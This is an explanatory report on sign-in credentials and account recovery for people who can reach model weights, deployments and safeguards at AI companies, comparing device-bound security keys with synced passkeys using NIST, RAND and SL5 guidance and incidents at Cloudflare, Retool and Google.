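# Device-bound and recoverable credentials for people who control high-risk AI systems

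## How sign-in keys, syncing and account recovery work

A sign-in credential is something a person uses to prove to a computer system that an account is theirs, such as a password, a code from a phone or a cryptographic key. Some credentials are locked to one piece of hardware, while others can be copied, synced between devices or restored from a backup after a loss. This convenience adds little risk for a shopping account. The risk can be much greater for an account that leads into the systems of a company that builds advanced AI, because whoever restores the credential gets access to everything the account can reach.

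The people with such accounts fall roughly into three groups. The first is researchers and infrastructure engineers, who work on the computing clusters where companies train models. The model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) have to be on those clusters during training, which is why OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* counts the credentials for research systems as part of the attack surface. A thief with an engineer's account could copy as much of the weights as that engineer's permissions allow. Companies can reduce that amount. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, an older description of OpenAI's set-up, mentions time-limited access for researchers and a rule that several people must approve infrastructure changes.

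Operators deploy models, roll them back to earlier versions and shut them down. OpenAI, for example, paused some model runs in its research clusters after an incident. Someone who stole an operator's account could weaken a safeguard or redeploy a withdrawn model.

Vetted users outside the AI companies also have access to restricted tools. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is more permissive for vetted users, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets access. In September OpenAI said it would limit the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic gives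 selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model with large gains in finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Someone who steals one of these accounts can use the restricted tool without breaking into the AI company.

### One sign-in for many systems

Most companies use an identity provider, a central system that signs employees in and confirms their identity to other internal systems, so that each system doesn't have to check passwords or keys itself. When an engineer opens an internal tool, they first sign in with the identity provider. It then sends the tool a signed message stating who the engineer is and when they signed in, and the tool lets them in based on that message. This arrangement is called single sign-on. OpenAI built the identity layer of its research environment on Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, according to its older post *Securing research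 infrastructure for advanced AI*.

A white paper from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind much of the work on passkeys, points out that single sign-on lets staff register their sign-in keys only with the identity provider instead of with every application. However, *SoK* (Blessing, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a survey of web sign-in and recovery methods, calls single sign-on a single point of failure and so an attractive target. Anyone who can sign in to the identity provider as an engineer can usually reach every tool that the engineer signs in to through it, so the strength of this sign-in matters more than that of any other.

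### Shared secrets and public keys

A password is a secret shared between the user, who sends it at every sign-in, and the service, which stores something derived from it. An attacker can therefore target either the user or the service. Services normally store a hash, a scrambled form that cannot be reversed, but an attacker who steals the database can guess passwords offline, hash each guess and compare the results. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which contains the US standards institute NIST's rules for sign-in, puts the speed of such guessing at many billions of hashes per second.

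One-time codes are an improvement, but a smaller one than they appear to be. The user's phone app and the service both hold the same seed, a secret number from which they compute a short code that changes about every half minute. A recorded code therefore soon stops working. Guessing is also unlikely to work, because NIST's rules allow at most 100 consecutive failures, and 100 guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But the seed is still stored in two places, and the user still types the code into whatever page prompts for it.

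Public-key sign-in does not require the user and the service to share a secret. The user's authenticator (the device or software that holds the credential) creates two mathematically linked keys. It signs messages with the private key, and the service checks the signatures with the public key, which cannot be used to produce them. The service stores only the public key, so a thief who copies its whole database cannot use the data to sign in.

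### WebAuthn step by step

WebAuthn is the web standard for this kind of sign-in. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the current version, Level 3, in August 2026 as W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). It forms part of FIDO2, a wider set of standards that also covers how a browser talks to a separate device. People commonly call the resulting credential a passkey. (W3C's own use of the word is narrower: a passkey there must also work when the user has not first typed a username.)

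Registration happens once for each key:

1. The user signs in to the service by some method it already accepts, or opens a new account.
2. The service sends the browser a random number, the challenge, together with an account identifier and the domain for which it wants a key.
3. The browser checks that the page is entitled to use that domain and passes the request to the authenticator.
4. The user approves with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
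5. The authenticator makes a new key pair for that domain and keeps the private key. It returns the public key and an identifier for the credential, sometimes with attestation, a signed statement from its maker about what kind of device it is.
6. The service checks the reply and stores the public key with the account.

Step 1 is easy to overlook, but if an employee can register a hardware key after signing in with only a password, a thief who has the password can register one too.

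Signing in later uses the stored pair:

1. The service sends a fresh random challenge. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, which allows about 3 × 10^38 values, so nobody can guess the next one or save up answers in advance.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, containing the challenge and the origin of the page that is asking. The origin is the exact web address up to the first slash after the host name, including the port if there is one. The browser fills this in from the page it has actually loaded.
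3. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to the requested domain and asks the user to approve.
4. The authenticator signs. What it signs is its own data (a hash of the domain, some flags, a counter) joined to a hash of the client data:

   signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

5. The service looks up the public key and runs its checks. The challenge must match the one it sent, the origin must be one it expects, and the domain hash must be right. A flag must show that the user was present, and the signature must be valid over all of it.
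6. If everything passes, the service issues a session token, so that the user need not sign again for every click.

Two of the smaller fields, the flags and the counter, matter for high-risk accounts. One flag records that somebody touched the device, and another records that the device checked a PIN or fingerprint. A service that wants the stronger check has to require it. The service never receives the fingerprint, only confirmation that the check succeeded. The check does not establish who the person is. W3C notes that several people can enrol fingerprints on one device or share its PIN, and they then all appear to the service as the same user. The counter, on authenticators that keep one, should rise with each use. If it does not, two copies of the private key may exist, although a malfunction or a service processing replies out of order can also cause this.

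### Why a look-alike site gets a code but no signature

Suppose a company's staff sign in at login.example.com, and an attacker has set up login.examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An engineer follows a link in a convincing message and lands on the fake page. The attacker's server then relays everything between the engineer and the real site, in both directions.

The attack works against a password and a one-time code. The engineer types both, the attacker's server forwards them within a second or two, and the real site accepts them because they are correct and the code has not expired. The attacker now has a signed-in session. The six digits contain no information about which page the engineer typed them into. Temoshok and colleagues therefore do not count any method that uses manual entry as phishing-resistant.

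Now suppose the engineer has a passkey. The attacker's server starts a sign-in at the real site, receives a genuine challenge and hands it to the engineer's browser. The fake page then has two options:

- It can ask for a signature from the key for example.com. The browser refuses, because a page on examp1e.com has no claim to that domain.
- It can ask for a signature for examp1e.com. The authenticator has no such key, since the engineer never registered one there.

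If a faulty authenticator signs anyway, the real site would still reject the sign-in because the client data would name login.examp1e.com as the origin. The attacker cannot correct the name in transit, because changing the client data changes its hash and the signature would no longer match.

This works whether or not the engineer notices the digit, which is the core of NIST's definition of phishing resistance. The protocol itself must keep usable sign-in proofs away from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

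The protection depends on the security of the domain the key is tied to. A key for example.com works on every subdomain of example.com, and W3C warns that malicious code on a forgotten subdomain, or on the sign-in page itself, can cancel all of WebAuthn's guarantees. A key for login.example.com is safer because fewer pages can ask for it. Level 3 also lets a service publish a list of other domains that may use its keys, and browsers that support the feature must handle at least five distinct names, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Anyone who can edit that list can add sites that may ask for a signature, so the list should have the same protection as the sign-in page.

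In a rarer attack, an impostor uses a fraudulently issued certificate for the real domain to present the correct name to the browser. US government smart cards resist this attack because they tie the signature to a specific encrypted connection. Temoshok and colleagues consider this more secure than binding to a domain name but accept both methods as phishing-resistant. Subdomains are probably a bigger risk for most companies.

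### Device-bound keys, synced keys and recovery

Everything so far holds wherever the private key lives. What differs between passkeys is whether the key can leave the authenticator that made it.

A device-bound key stays inside the protected hardware that creates it, stores it and signs with it. Neither the user nor software on the computer can read it out. The hardware may be a chip inside a laptop or phone, separate from the main processor, or a security key, which is a small device that the user plugs in or taps. NIST requires this kind of key at AAL3, the highest of its three assurance levels. If the device is lost or destroyed, the key is lost too. W3C's solution is to register several keys to one account, each on a different authenticator, so that the user has a spare.

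A provider such as Apple or Google copies a synced key, encrypted, to the user's other devices through a sync service. WebAuthn doesn't define how to do this, so each provider has built its own method. A synced key protects against look-alike sites as well as a device-bound one does, because the user's device still does the signing and the browser still records the site's origin in the data to be signed. But syncing adds another way to get hold of the key, and Blessing and colleagues conclude that the key's security in practice comes down to the security of the cloud account behind it. A service can tell synced keys from device-bound ones, up to a point, because the authenticator reports at registration whether the key is eligible for backup, and that property stays fixed for the life of the key.

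Synced keys are recoverable secrets, meaning sign-in secrets that their owner can restore after a loss. So are passwords in a password manager and backed-up seeds for one-time codes.

The word "recovery" covers two different events, and it helps to keep them apart. In one, the user gets the old credential back: a new phone downloads the synced key, and the service where the user signs in may never learn that anything happened. In the other, the credential is gone for good and the user regains the account. The service accepts some substitute proof and then lets the user register a new key. Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general kinds of substitute:

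- a recovery code that the user saved earlier;
- a code that the service sends to an address on file;
- a code that goes to a trusted contact;
- a repeat of the original identity check.

A device-bound key prevents the first event but not the second. An engineer who still has a spare key needs neither, and can sign in with it and register a replacement as usual.

Account recovery lets people in without their usual credential, so a thief who lacks the credential can try to use it too. Blessing and colleagues write that from an attacker's perspective there is "no distinction between authentication and recovery", and that whatever makes recovery easier for the user makes it easier for the attacker. NIST's guidelines also call the replacement of lost authenticators the weak point of many systems, partly because call centres cost money and organisations fall back on cheaper, less secure checks.

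An account is about as hard to take over as its easiest route in. Suppose an engineer signs in with a security key, but the company will register a new key for anyone who can read back a six-digit code sent to the engineer's email. A thief who gets into the mailbox can use the code to register their own key. WebAuthn's random challenge and origin check don't prevent this, because the thief doesn't need the engineer's key. Removing account recovery would block this attack, but an operator who lost the only key to an account could then be unable to shut down a model when it matters.

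## Deciding how strong each person's sign-in must be

A company can't sensibly give every employee the strictest sign-in and the strictest recovery rule. Most accounts don't justify the cost, and each extra restriction is one more way to lock somebody out. It has to decide account by account, in four steps:

1. List the roles that can reach sensitive systems. Include vetted outside users, and the administrators who can reset other people's sign-in.
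2. Write down what each account can do alone, with no second person approving.
3. Name the most capable attacker that the company wants to keep out of the account.
4. Choose the credential and the recovery rule together, so that both would stop that attacker.

The list in step 1 should be based on access rather than job titles. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, want companies to give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Companies would review these levels every year and whenever someone's duties change significantly. An administrator who can register a new key for a weight custodian can in effect sign in as that custodian, so both belong on the same level.

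How much one account can do alone depends heavily on how it reaches the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect model weights from theft, describes a set-up in which researchers may run any code on the weights, but each may take out only 1 GB of results a month. A thief with one such account would need 1,000 months to take out a 1 TB model. A compressed or partial copy might be good enough, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take 100 months. But a thief with 50 accounts would need only two months, so the number of accounts matters as well as the limit on each.

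Requiring a second person's approval also limits what one account can do, but it doesn't justify weak sign-in on either account, because a thief may hold both. For companies that expect state hackers, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code through which people use the weights. Without the delay, someone with access to several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight.

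Companies are more likely to split Step 4 between two teams than any other step, with security engineers choosing the key and the help desk writing the recovery rule. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and separates stolen credentials from attacks that bypass the main defences. The bypasses include "alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes", which describes a recovery route that is easier to pass than the usual sign-in.

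### Grading the sign-in: AAL1 to AAL3

NIST's three authentication assurance levels (AALs) grade the strength of a sign-in. Temoshok and colleagues revised them in July 2025, replacing the 2017 rules. A "factor" is one kind of proof, such as a password, a device or a fingerprint.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
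| Private key that can leave its device | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest session before a new sign-in | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Recommended limit on inactivity | None | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

At AAL2, a company must offer staff a phishing-resistant option, but staff can still sign in with a password and a six-digit code. NIST requires federal agencies to go further and make their staff, contractors and partners use phishing-resistant sign-in for federal information systems.

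At AAL3, the user must have a phishing-resistant authenticator whose private key stays in isolated, protected hardware. They can unlock it with a PIN or fingerprint, or use a simpler key together with a password. Temoshok and colleagues bar synced keys from AAL3 because a synced key has to leave one device to reach another.

A security policy that requires "multi-factor" sign-in may still allow one-time codes. A policy that requires "phishing-resistant" sign-in rules out those codes but still allows synced keys. A company commits to device-bound keys only if its policy specifies AAL3 or keys that nobody can export.

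NIST's rules bind US federal agencies, except for their national security systems. AI companies and everyone else may adopt them voluntarily. The agency's rule would cover an AI company's engineer who signs in to a federal system as a contractor, but not that engineer's access to the company's own training cluster. A company could require AAL3 for access to model weights and AAL2 for everything else. NIST also allows step-up authentication, in which someone who has signed in at a lower level authenticates at a higher one before opening something sensitive.

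Temoshok and colleagues designed these levels to protect against credential theft, and they see very few technical ways to stop people from willingly sharing their own credentials. An engineer who steals weights with their own account will pass an AAL3 check. The levels also don't specify which attacker a company should prepare for. NIST covers the choice of level in a companion volume, but that volume is about digital identity services in general, and model weights are an unusual thing to protect.

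### Grading the attacker: five security levels

RAND instead defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker operation a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions on sign-in and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Two factors, usually a password plus a text message or an app; single sign-on |
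| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | FIDO authentication or hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by at least two people for sensitive code; no permanent access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Automatic checks on each device before it joins the network; random passwords and keys of at least 128 bits |
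| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover lost keys |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets.

RAND asks for security keys as early as SL2, to protect the weights, any code that can reach them, and any settings that affect the system's security. Its wording, "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys", is slightly loose because FIDO credentials can also be synced keys. A company could argue that these qualify, although RAND's example, the YubiKey brand of security key, suggests that it had separate hardware in mind. RAND is stricter than NIST about how often staff use the key. It asks them to use it for every sensitive action, or again once about 60 seconds have passed since the last time, while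 NIST recommends a limit of 15 minutes without activity, even at AAL3.

Above SL2, most of the additions concern controls around the key, such as limits on how many people have access. At SL3, RAND suggests a maximum of 100 people who can run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 who have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of the experts it consulted wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Small numbers make strict sign-in more practical, because issuing spare keys and checking identity in person is a modest job for 50 people but not for several thousand.

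At SL5, RAND allows no alternative access and no retrieval system for any key that encrypts the weights or gives access to them. If someone loses the password or security key, the data are permanently lost, and nobody can escalate a request to get in. This prevents attackers from using the recovery process to gain access, but it also means that a mistake can destroy a copy of the model. A second key that the company registers in advance arguably doesn't break the rule, because it is an ordinary credential and not a way to retrieve a lost one, but RAND doesn't settle the point.

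All of this rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and says the result is not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Requiring hardware keys on sensitive accounts is therefore well supported, but abolishing recovery is much more open to dispute. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5.

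### The SL5 draft and the industry brief

A separate group is now trying to turn SL5 into a usable standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a collaboration between AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers. The group's draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and they want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

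The draft's only control under identification and authentication requires AI chips to prove their identity, with keys anchored in their own hardware, before they exchange data. It has no equivalent rule yet for the staff who use the chips, because Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. They plan to take most other controls from existing high-security baselines, in particular one that the US Department of Defense uses. Security keys are quick to buy, so their absence from the draft is weak evidence of what the finished standard will require.

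Two other parts of the draft do affect sign-in. Critical operations on weights need two authorised people, at least one of whom must hold the highest sensitivity level. The network that holds the weights has no outside connections, and the draft bans wireless devices from the rooms where people use it. A cloud service could hardly deliver a synced key to a computer there, so staff would need a credential that works locally, most likely a plug-in security key.

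The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, sets a more modest baseline. Its *Issue Brief* recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and advises against static or persistent credentials. For the most privileged parts of a network, it calls for additional layers of security, such as security keys. It also recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. A company could follow all of these recommendations with synced keys. The Forum presents the brief as a starting point that may not suit every company.

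### What AI companies commit to

The same reading works for companies' own statements: do they promise device-bound keys, or phishing-resistant sign-in of any kind, or neither?

Anthropic has said most about two-person approval. *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical production systems, and staff must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. The post doesn't name a type of sign-in credential. Two years later, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, known as ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. The abstract of *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists four security measures: limits on outgoing bandwidth, change management procedures, control over software on staff devices, and two-person authorisation. In its announcement, Anthropic put the total at more than 100 controls and confirmed that the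 two-person rule covers access to model weights. These measures limit what a stolen account can do, but they don't show whether its owner signs in with a device-bound key.

Anthropic has been more exact about attackers, which is the harder part of the four-step procedure. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, quotes the groups that the ASL-3 standard is meant to resist, including organised cybercrime groups, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The post argues that the corporate teams must include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. The narrowed standard roughly matches SL3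 without its most skilled insiders. By RAND's standards, a company facing those attackers needs hardware keys or their FIDO equivalent for access to model weights, but this requirement is inferred from the threat and not taken from a published promise.

OpenAI staff sign in to the company's research environment through Entra ID, but this doesn't show which credentials they use, because Entra ID accepts several kinds, from passwords with app codes to security keys. OpenAI has also published sign-in rules for outside users of its most capable cyber models, though its own engineers may face stricter or looser rules.

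Google DeepMind's connection to the standards is less direct. Google is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which based its brief on members' published information and talks with their security experts. Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former security chief, contributed to the RAND study and the SL5 draft. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief also contributed to the draft. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that contributors to the draft haven't necessarily endorsed everything in it. None of these documents commits Google DeepMind to a particular credential for its staff.

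Of these rules for staff, only AAL3 plainly requires a key that can't leave its hardware. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its policy could name AAL3 as the standard.

### Five roles worked through

The table below applies the standards rather than quoting them. NIST does not assign assurance levels to jobs at AI companies, and RAND gives little guidance on recovery below SL5. The attacker column uses RAND's levels as shorthand.

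| Role | Attacker to plan for | Minimum credential | Permitted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight access | State hackers and insiders (SL4, or SL5 if the company aims that high) | AAL3 with a device-bound key, on a device that the company has checked; a second person approves | A spare device-bound key registered in advance; failing that, a new key in person with two approvers. At SL5, no recovery of lost keys |
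| Production deployment | Crime groups, insiders and state hackers (SL3 to SL4) | AAL3 with a device-bound key; a second person approves releases | A spare key, or a new one in person; an emergency account that can roll back or shut down a model but not release one |
| Safeguard configuration | Crime groups and insiders (SL3) | AAL3 with a device-bound key; a second person approves any loosening | A spare key, or a new one in person; an emergency account that can tighten safeguards but not loosen them |
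| Ordinary research | Professional hackers (SL2) | AAL2 with phishing resistance compulsory; a synced key in a company-managed account is enough | Restoring the synced key to a company device, or a repeat identity check |
| Office systems | Amateurs and opportunists (SL1 to SL2) | As for ordinary research | Restoring the synced key, or a saved recovery code |

The emergency accounts exist because a lockout does the most harm in production, where waiting for a second approver could also delay shutting down a misbehaving model. In its general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in part, NIST tells organisations to weigh this risk before they require two people for actions that may be needed immediately for public safety. Limiting the emergency accounts to shutting models down and tightening restrictions makes them less attractive to steal, although a thief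 could still use them to cause an outage.

The row for ordinary research is the easiest to dispute. It holds only if the account can't read weights or change the code that protects them. If a researcher can run arbitrary code next to the weights with no limit on output, the account belongs in the top row, whatever the person's title. A cautious company might also give every researcher a device-bound key, since a thief who gets into one research account can look for a way into others. But the company would then have more lost keys to replace, and so more recovery requests for an attacker to imitate.

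Office accounts can have looser sign-in rules only if they can't be used to recover accounts with stricter ones. If a company sends recovery codes for model weight access to an office mailbox, that access is only as secure as the mailbox.

Many people will hold more than one role. Step-up authentication lets an engineer use a single account for both research and weight access, with a synced key for the first and a security key for the second. Recovery is harder to divide by role, because a thief who could recover the account by an easy route could then register a new security key. Temoshok and colleagues set recovery requirements partly by assurance level, and an account that can reach AAL3 needs the AAL3 rules even if its owner mostly does ordinary research. The alternative is a separate account for weight access, with its own key and recovery rule, and no way to reset either account from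 the other.

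## Choosing between device-bound keys and recoverable secrets

A company that requires AAL3 for its most sensitive accounts cannot use synced keys for them. It still has to decide whether the people who use those accounts should carry a separate security key or use the chip in their laptop, and whether a synced key is good enough for everyone else. Both decisions depend on where the private key is stored and what an attacker would need to copy or use it.

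### Where the private key is stored

A security key keeps its private keys in a secure element, a small microcontroller built for storing secrets and signing with them.

Most work laptops have a similar chip built in. Windows machines have a trusted platform module (TPM), and Apple's have a Secure Enclave. Some private keys are stored in the chip's own memory. Others are encrypted under a second key that never leaves the chip, then saved on the laptop's disk. *Pass the Passkey*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Chrome on Windows protects one of its own keys by this second method. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it on another machine, because only the original chip can decrypt it. Keys protected by either kind of hardware are therefore device-bound. But the user can unplug a security key, while the built-in chip is always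 connected to the laptop and any malware on it.

A synced key must be able to leave the device, so secure hardware can't confine it. On a phone, the credential manager stores the key in encrypted form and decrypts it to sign. In Google's system for laptops and desktops, the computer stores the encrypted keys, but an isolated part of Google's servers, the cloud authenticator, decrypts the right one and signs with it on request.

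### How a synced key reaches a new device

Google (2022) describes the process for Android phones:

1. The phone creates the key pair and encrypts the private key with an encryption key that only the user's own devices can access.
2. It uploads the encrypted private key. Google stores this copy but can't decrypt it.
3. When the user sets up a new phone with the old one at hand, the old phone transfers the encryption key to the new one.
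4. If the old phone is lost or broken, the new one fetches the encryption key from an online backup. The user must be signed in to the Google account and must enter the screen lock (a PIN, pattern or password) of a device that had the key.

In step 4 the user needs only the old phone's PIN, not the phone. Secure hardware on Google's servers checks each attempt and blocks that PIN after at most 10 wrong entries in a row. The limit applies to each device separately, so an attacker who has got into the account of someone with three devices may have 30 guesses. The chance of guessing at least one of the PINs is then about 3 in 100,000 if they are random six-digit numbers and about 3 in 1,000 if they have four digits, and real PINs are easier to guess than random ones. An old screen lock can still unlock the backup for up to 64 days after the user removes it, but it stops working as soon as the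 user sets a different one.

In September 2024 Google extended syncing to Windows, macOS and Linux, and introduced a separate password manager PIN for adding devices. The PIN protects a single master secret which, according to Unit 42, encrypts all of the account's synced keys.

Apple uses a similar backup for its password store, the iCloud Keychain. The user's device encrypts a copy of the keychain and uploads it. According to Apple, the device then encrypts the keys to that copy with both the user's security code and the public key of a cluster of hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers for guarding keys. To restore the keychain after losing every device, the user signs in with the account password, responds to a text message sent to a registered phone number and enters the security code. The modules can check the code without receiving it.

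According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a user who guesses wrong several times has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth wrong guess, the modules destroy the backup and the keychain "is lost forever". Apple has destroyed the administrators' cards that would let anyone change this rule. Syncing can therefore end in a permanent lockout too, although a user who still has a working device keeps the keys on it.

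These designs look strong against guessing and against a dishonest employee at Apple or Google, but they are weaker against somebody who persuades the user to help. A user can type a password, texted code or PIN into a fake page or read it out over the phone. A fake site can't phish the synced key itself, but it may be able to phish everything an attacker needs to restore that key on another device. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring a security key for the cloud account.

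### Who can end up with a copy

Büttner and Gruschka (2025), in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, sort passkeys into four access levels, with more risk at each step:

- device-bound, where the key stays on the device that made it;
- synced, where a provider copies it between one user's devices;
- shared, where the user also gives it to other people;
- exported, where the user saves it to a file outside the provider's protection.

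Many credential managers offer syncing, sharing and export together. A company that accepts synced keys may therefore also accept shared and exported ones, unless it can turn off sharing and export.

Büttner and Gruschka then rate passkeys on 25 benefits that the computer scientist Joseph Bonneau and colleagues drew up in 2012 for comparing passwords with their possible replacements. Eight concern usability, six deployment and eleven security. Device-bound keys offer all eleven security benefits. Synced keys fall short on two because they require trust in a third party and only partly resist "internal observation", which includes malware reading a key from the device's memory. Synced keys do better on recovery from loss, which device-bound keys don't offer. They are still rated as offering it only partially, because a user may have only one device or may forget the master password.

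The list counts all eleven benefits equally, but someone trying to steal model weights would concentrate on the two that are missing. Büttner and Gruschka conclude that the security of synced keys rests mainly with the provider and varies widely with how people set up and use the service. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who left out multi-factor sign-in and the details of how each provider authenticates users and stores their keys. The ratings are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often attackers exploit them.

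### Comparing the options attack by attack

| Attack | Security key | Chip in the laptop | Synced key | Stored password or synced one-time-code seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Resists | Resists | Resists, but the cloud account behind it may not | Fails |
| Takeover of the sync account | No effect | No effect | Can give up the key, usually if the attacker also knows a PIN | Can give up the secret |
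| Malware on the laptop | Can't copy the key; normally needs a touch to use it | Can't copy the key; may be able to use it | May copy the key | Can copy the secret |
| Theft of the device | Thief needs a PIN or fingerprint, if the service requires one | Thief needs a PIN or fingerprint | The same, but the PIN may also help to restore the key elsewhere | Thief has to unlock the device or app |
| Sharing | Owner hands over the key | Owner hands over the laptop | Owner can often send a copy | Owner can send a copy |
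| Flaw in the chip | Attacker may clone the key after handling it | Much the same | Little effect; flaws in the provider's software matter more | Little effect |

**Phishing.** On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within less than a minute that linked to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The attackers had registered the domain less than 40 minutes earlier. Their page could relay passwords and one-time codes to them in real time. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried these on the real site but couldn't get past the security key that Cloudflare required for every application (Cloudflare, 2022). Attackers did break into the communications company Twilio in a very similar campaign at about the same time.

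This is Cloudflare's own account, and it also advertises the company's security products. Its central point is still convincing, because three people fell for the trick and the attackers got nothing from it. But it is weak evidence for device-bound keys in particular, because a synced key wouldn't have signed for the fake domain either. The attackers also apparently didn't try to have a lost key replaced, so the incident didn't test Cloudflare's recovery process.

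Büttner and Gruschka point out that even a long, random password stored in a manager can be phished, because the user can paste it into a fake login page.

**Takeover of the sync account.** In August 2023, an employee of Retool, which makes a platform for building software, followed a link in a text message and signed in to a fake page. The attacker then phoned, using a deepfake of a colleague's voice, and persuaded the employee to read out another one-time code. The attacker used that code to add their own device to the employee's account at Okta, Retool's identity provider, and from there got into the employee's Google account.

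The employee's authenticator app had been syncing its one-time-code seeds to that Google account. The attacker could now generate the codes for Retool's internal network and administration systems, and used them to take over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry. The sync had turned Retool's multi-factor sign-in into single-factor sign-in without its administrators noticing. Retool blames Google for turning the sync on by default and giving administrators no central way to disable it.

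Retool has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but by its own account the breach started with a phished password and codes, and a rule that let a caller enrol a new device with a code, not with the synced seeds. Syncing made the damage much worse, because access to one account then gave access to several others. Synced passkeys might have been safer, since Google also asks for a device's screen lock before restoring them. But someone who had already persuaded an employee to read out a code could have asked for a PIN too.

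Some products don't have that second barrier. Büttner and Gruschka found passkey providers that use one master password both to sign in to the account and to decrypt everything stored in it. The provider is also a target, as the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass showed.

NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its sign-in rules, lists four threats from syncing and ways to reduce each:

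| Threat | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Another person misuses a shared key | Device management that blocks sharing; a way for users to see where their keys are |
| Attackers break into the sync service | Store only encrypted keys; add hardware security modules; check the service against a security baseline |
| Attackers get in through a user's sync account or its recovery process | Require AAL2 sign-in to add a device; restrict recovery through managed accounts; notify the user of every recovery; encrypt keys with a secret unknown to the provider |
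| Nobody can cancel a person's keys everywhere at once | Use single sign-on, so that fewer keys exist; manage authenticators from one central account |

The measures in the third row matter most for high-risk accounts. They would make an attack like the one on Retool harder but not impossible, because AAL2 still allows one-time codes. Companies should require a phishing-resistant method for adding a device to these accounts.

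In August 2026, Unit 42 demonstrated three attacks on Google's synced keys in Chrome on Windows. Each began with malware running on the victim's laptop without administrator rights. In the first, the attackers signed in to the victim's accounts without the victim touching or unlocking anything. In the second, they registered their own verification key by exploiting how a laptop rejoins the sync service. They could then sign in from another machine as if the victim had entered a PIN. In the third, they obtained the master secret and with it every synced key. Google had no way to change that secret, so the attackers could also have obtained any keys the victim created later.

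The third attack is the most relevant to recovery. Google designed its cloud authenticator to keep the master secret off laptops. This worked in everyday use, but a laptop that joined or rejoined the account received the secret through the recovery process. After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google stopped Chrome from writing the secret to a log, but the secret still passed through the browser's memory when Unit 42 published its findings. The research comes from a company that sells protection against malware, and it covers only one provider on one operating system, so other sync services may be better or worse.

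Device-bound keys don't make an infected laptop safe either. In the first attack, malware couldn't copy the key that the TPM protected, but it could make the chip sign with it, because the chip didn't require a touch or a PIN. Security keys normally require a touch for each signature, which prevents silent use, but they usually have no screen, so users can't see which request they are approving. Malware can also wait until the user has signed in and steal the session token.

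The advantage of a device-bound key is clearest after a company discovers malware on a laptop. The company can clean or replace the laptop, end the open sessions and keep using the same security key. If an attacker has copied a synced key, the company has to replace that key at every service that accepts it.

Someone who steals a device can do little without its PIN or the owner's fingerprint, whether the key on it is device-bound or recoverable, because the hardware limits the number of guesses. The exception is a security key used with a service that requires only a password and a touch of the key, since anyone who has the key and knows the password can sign in.

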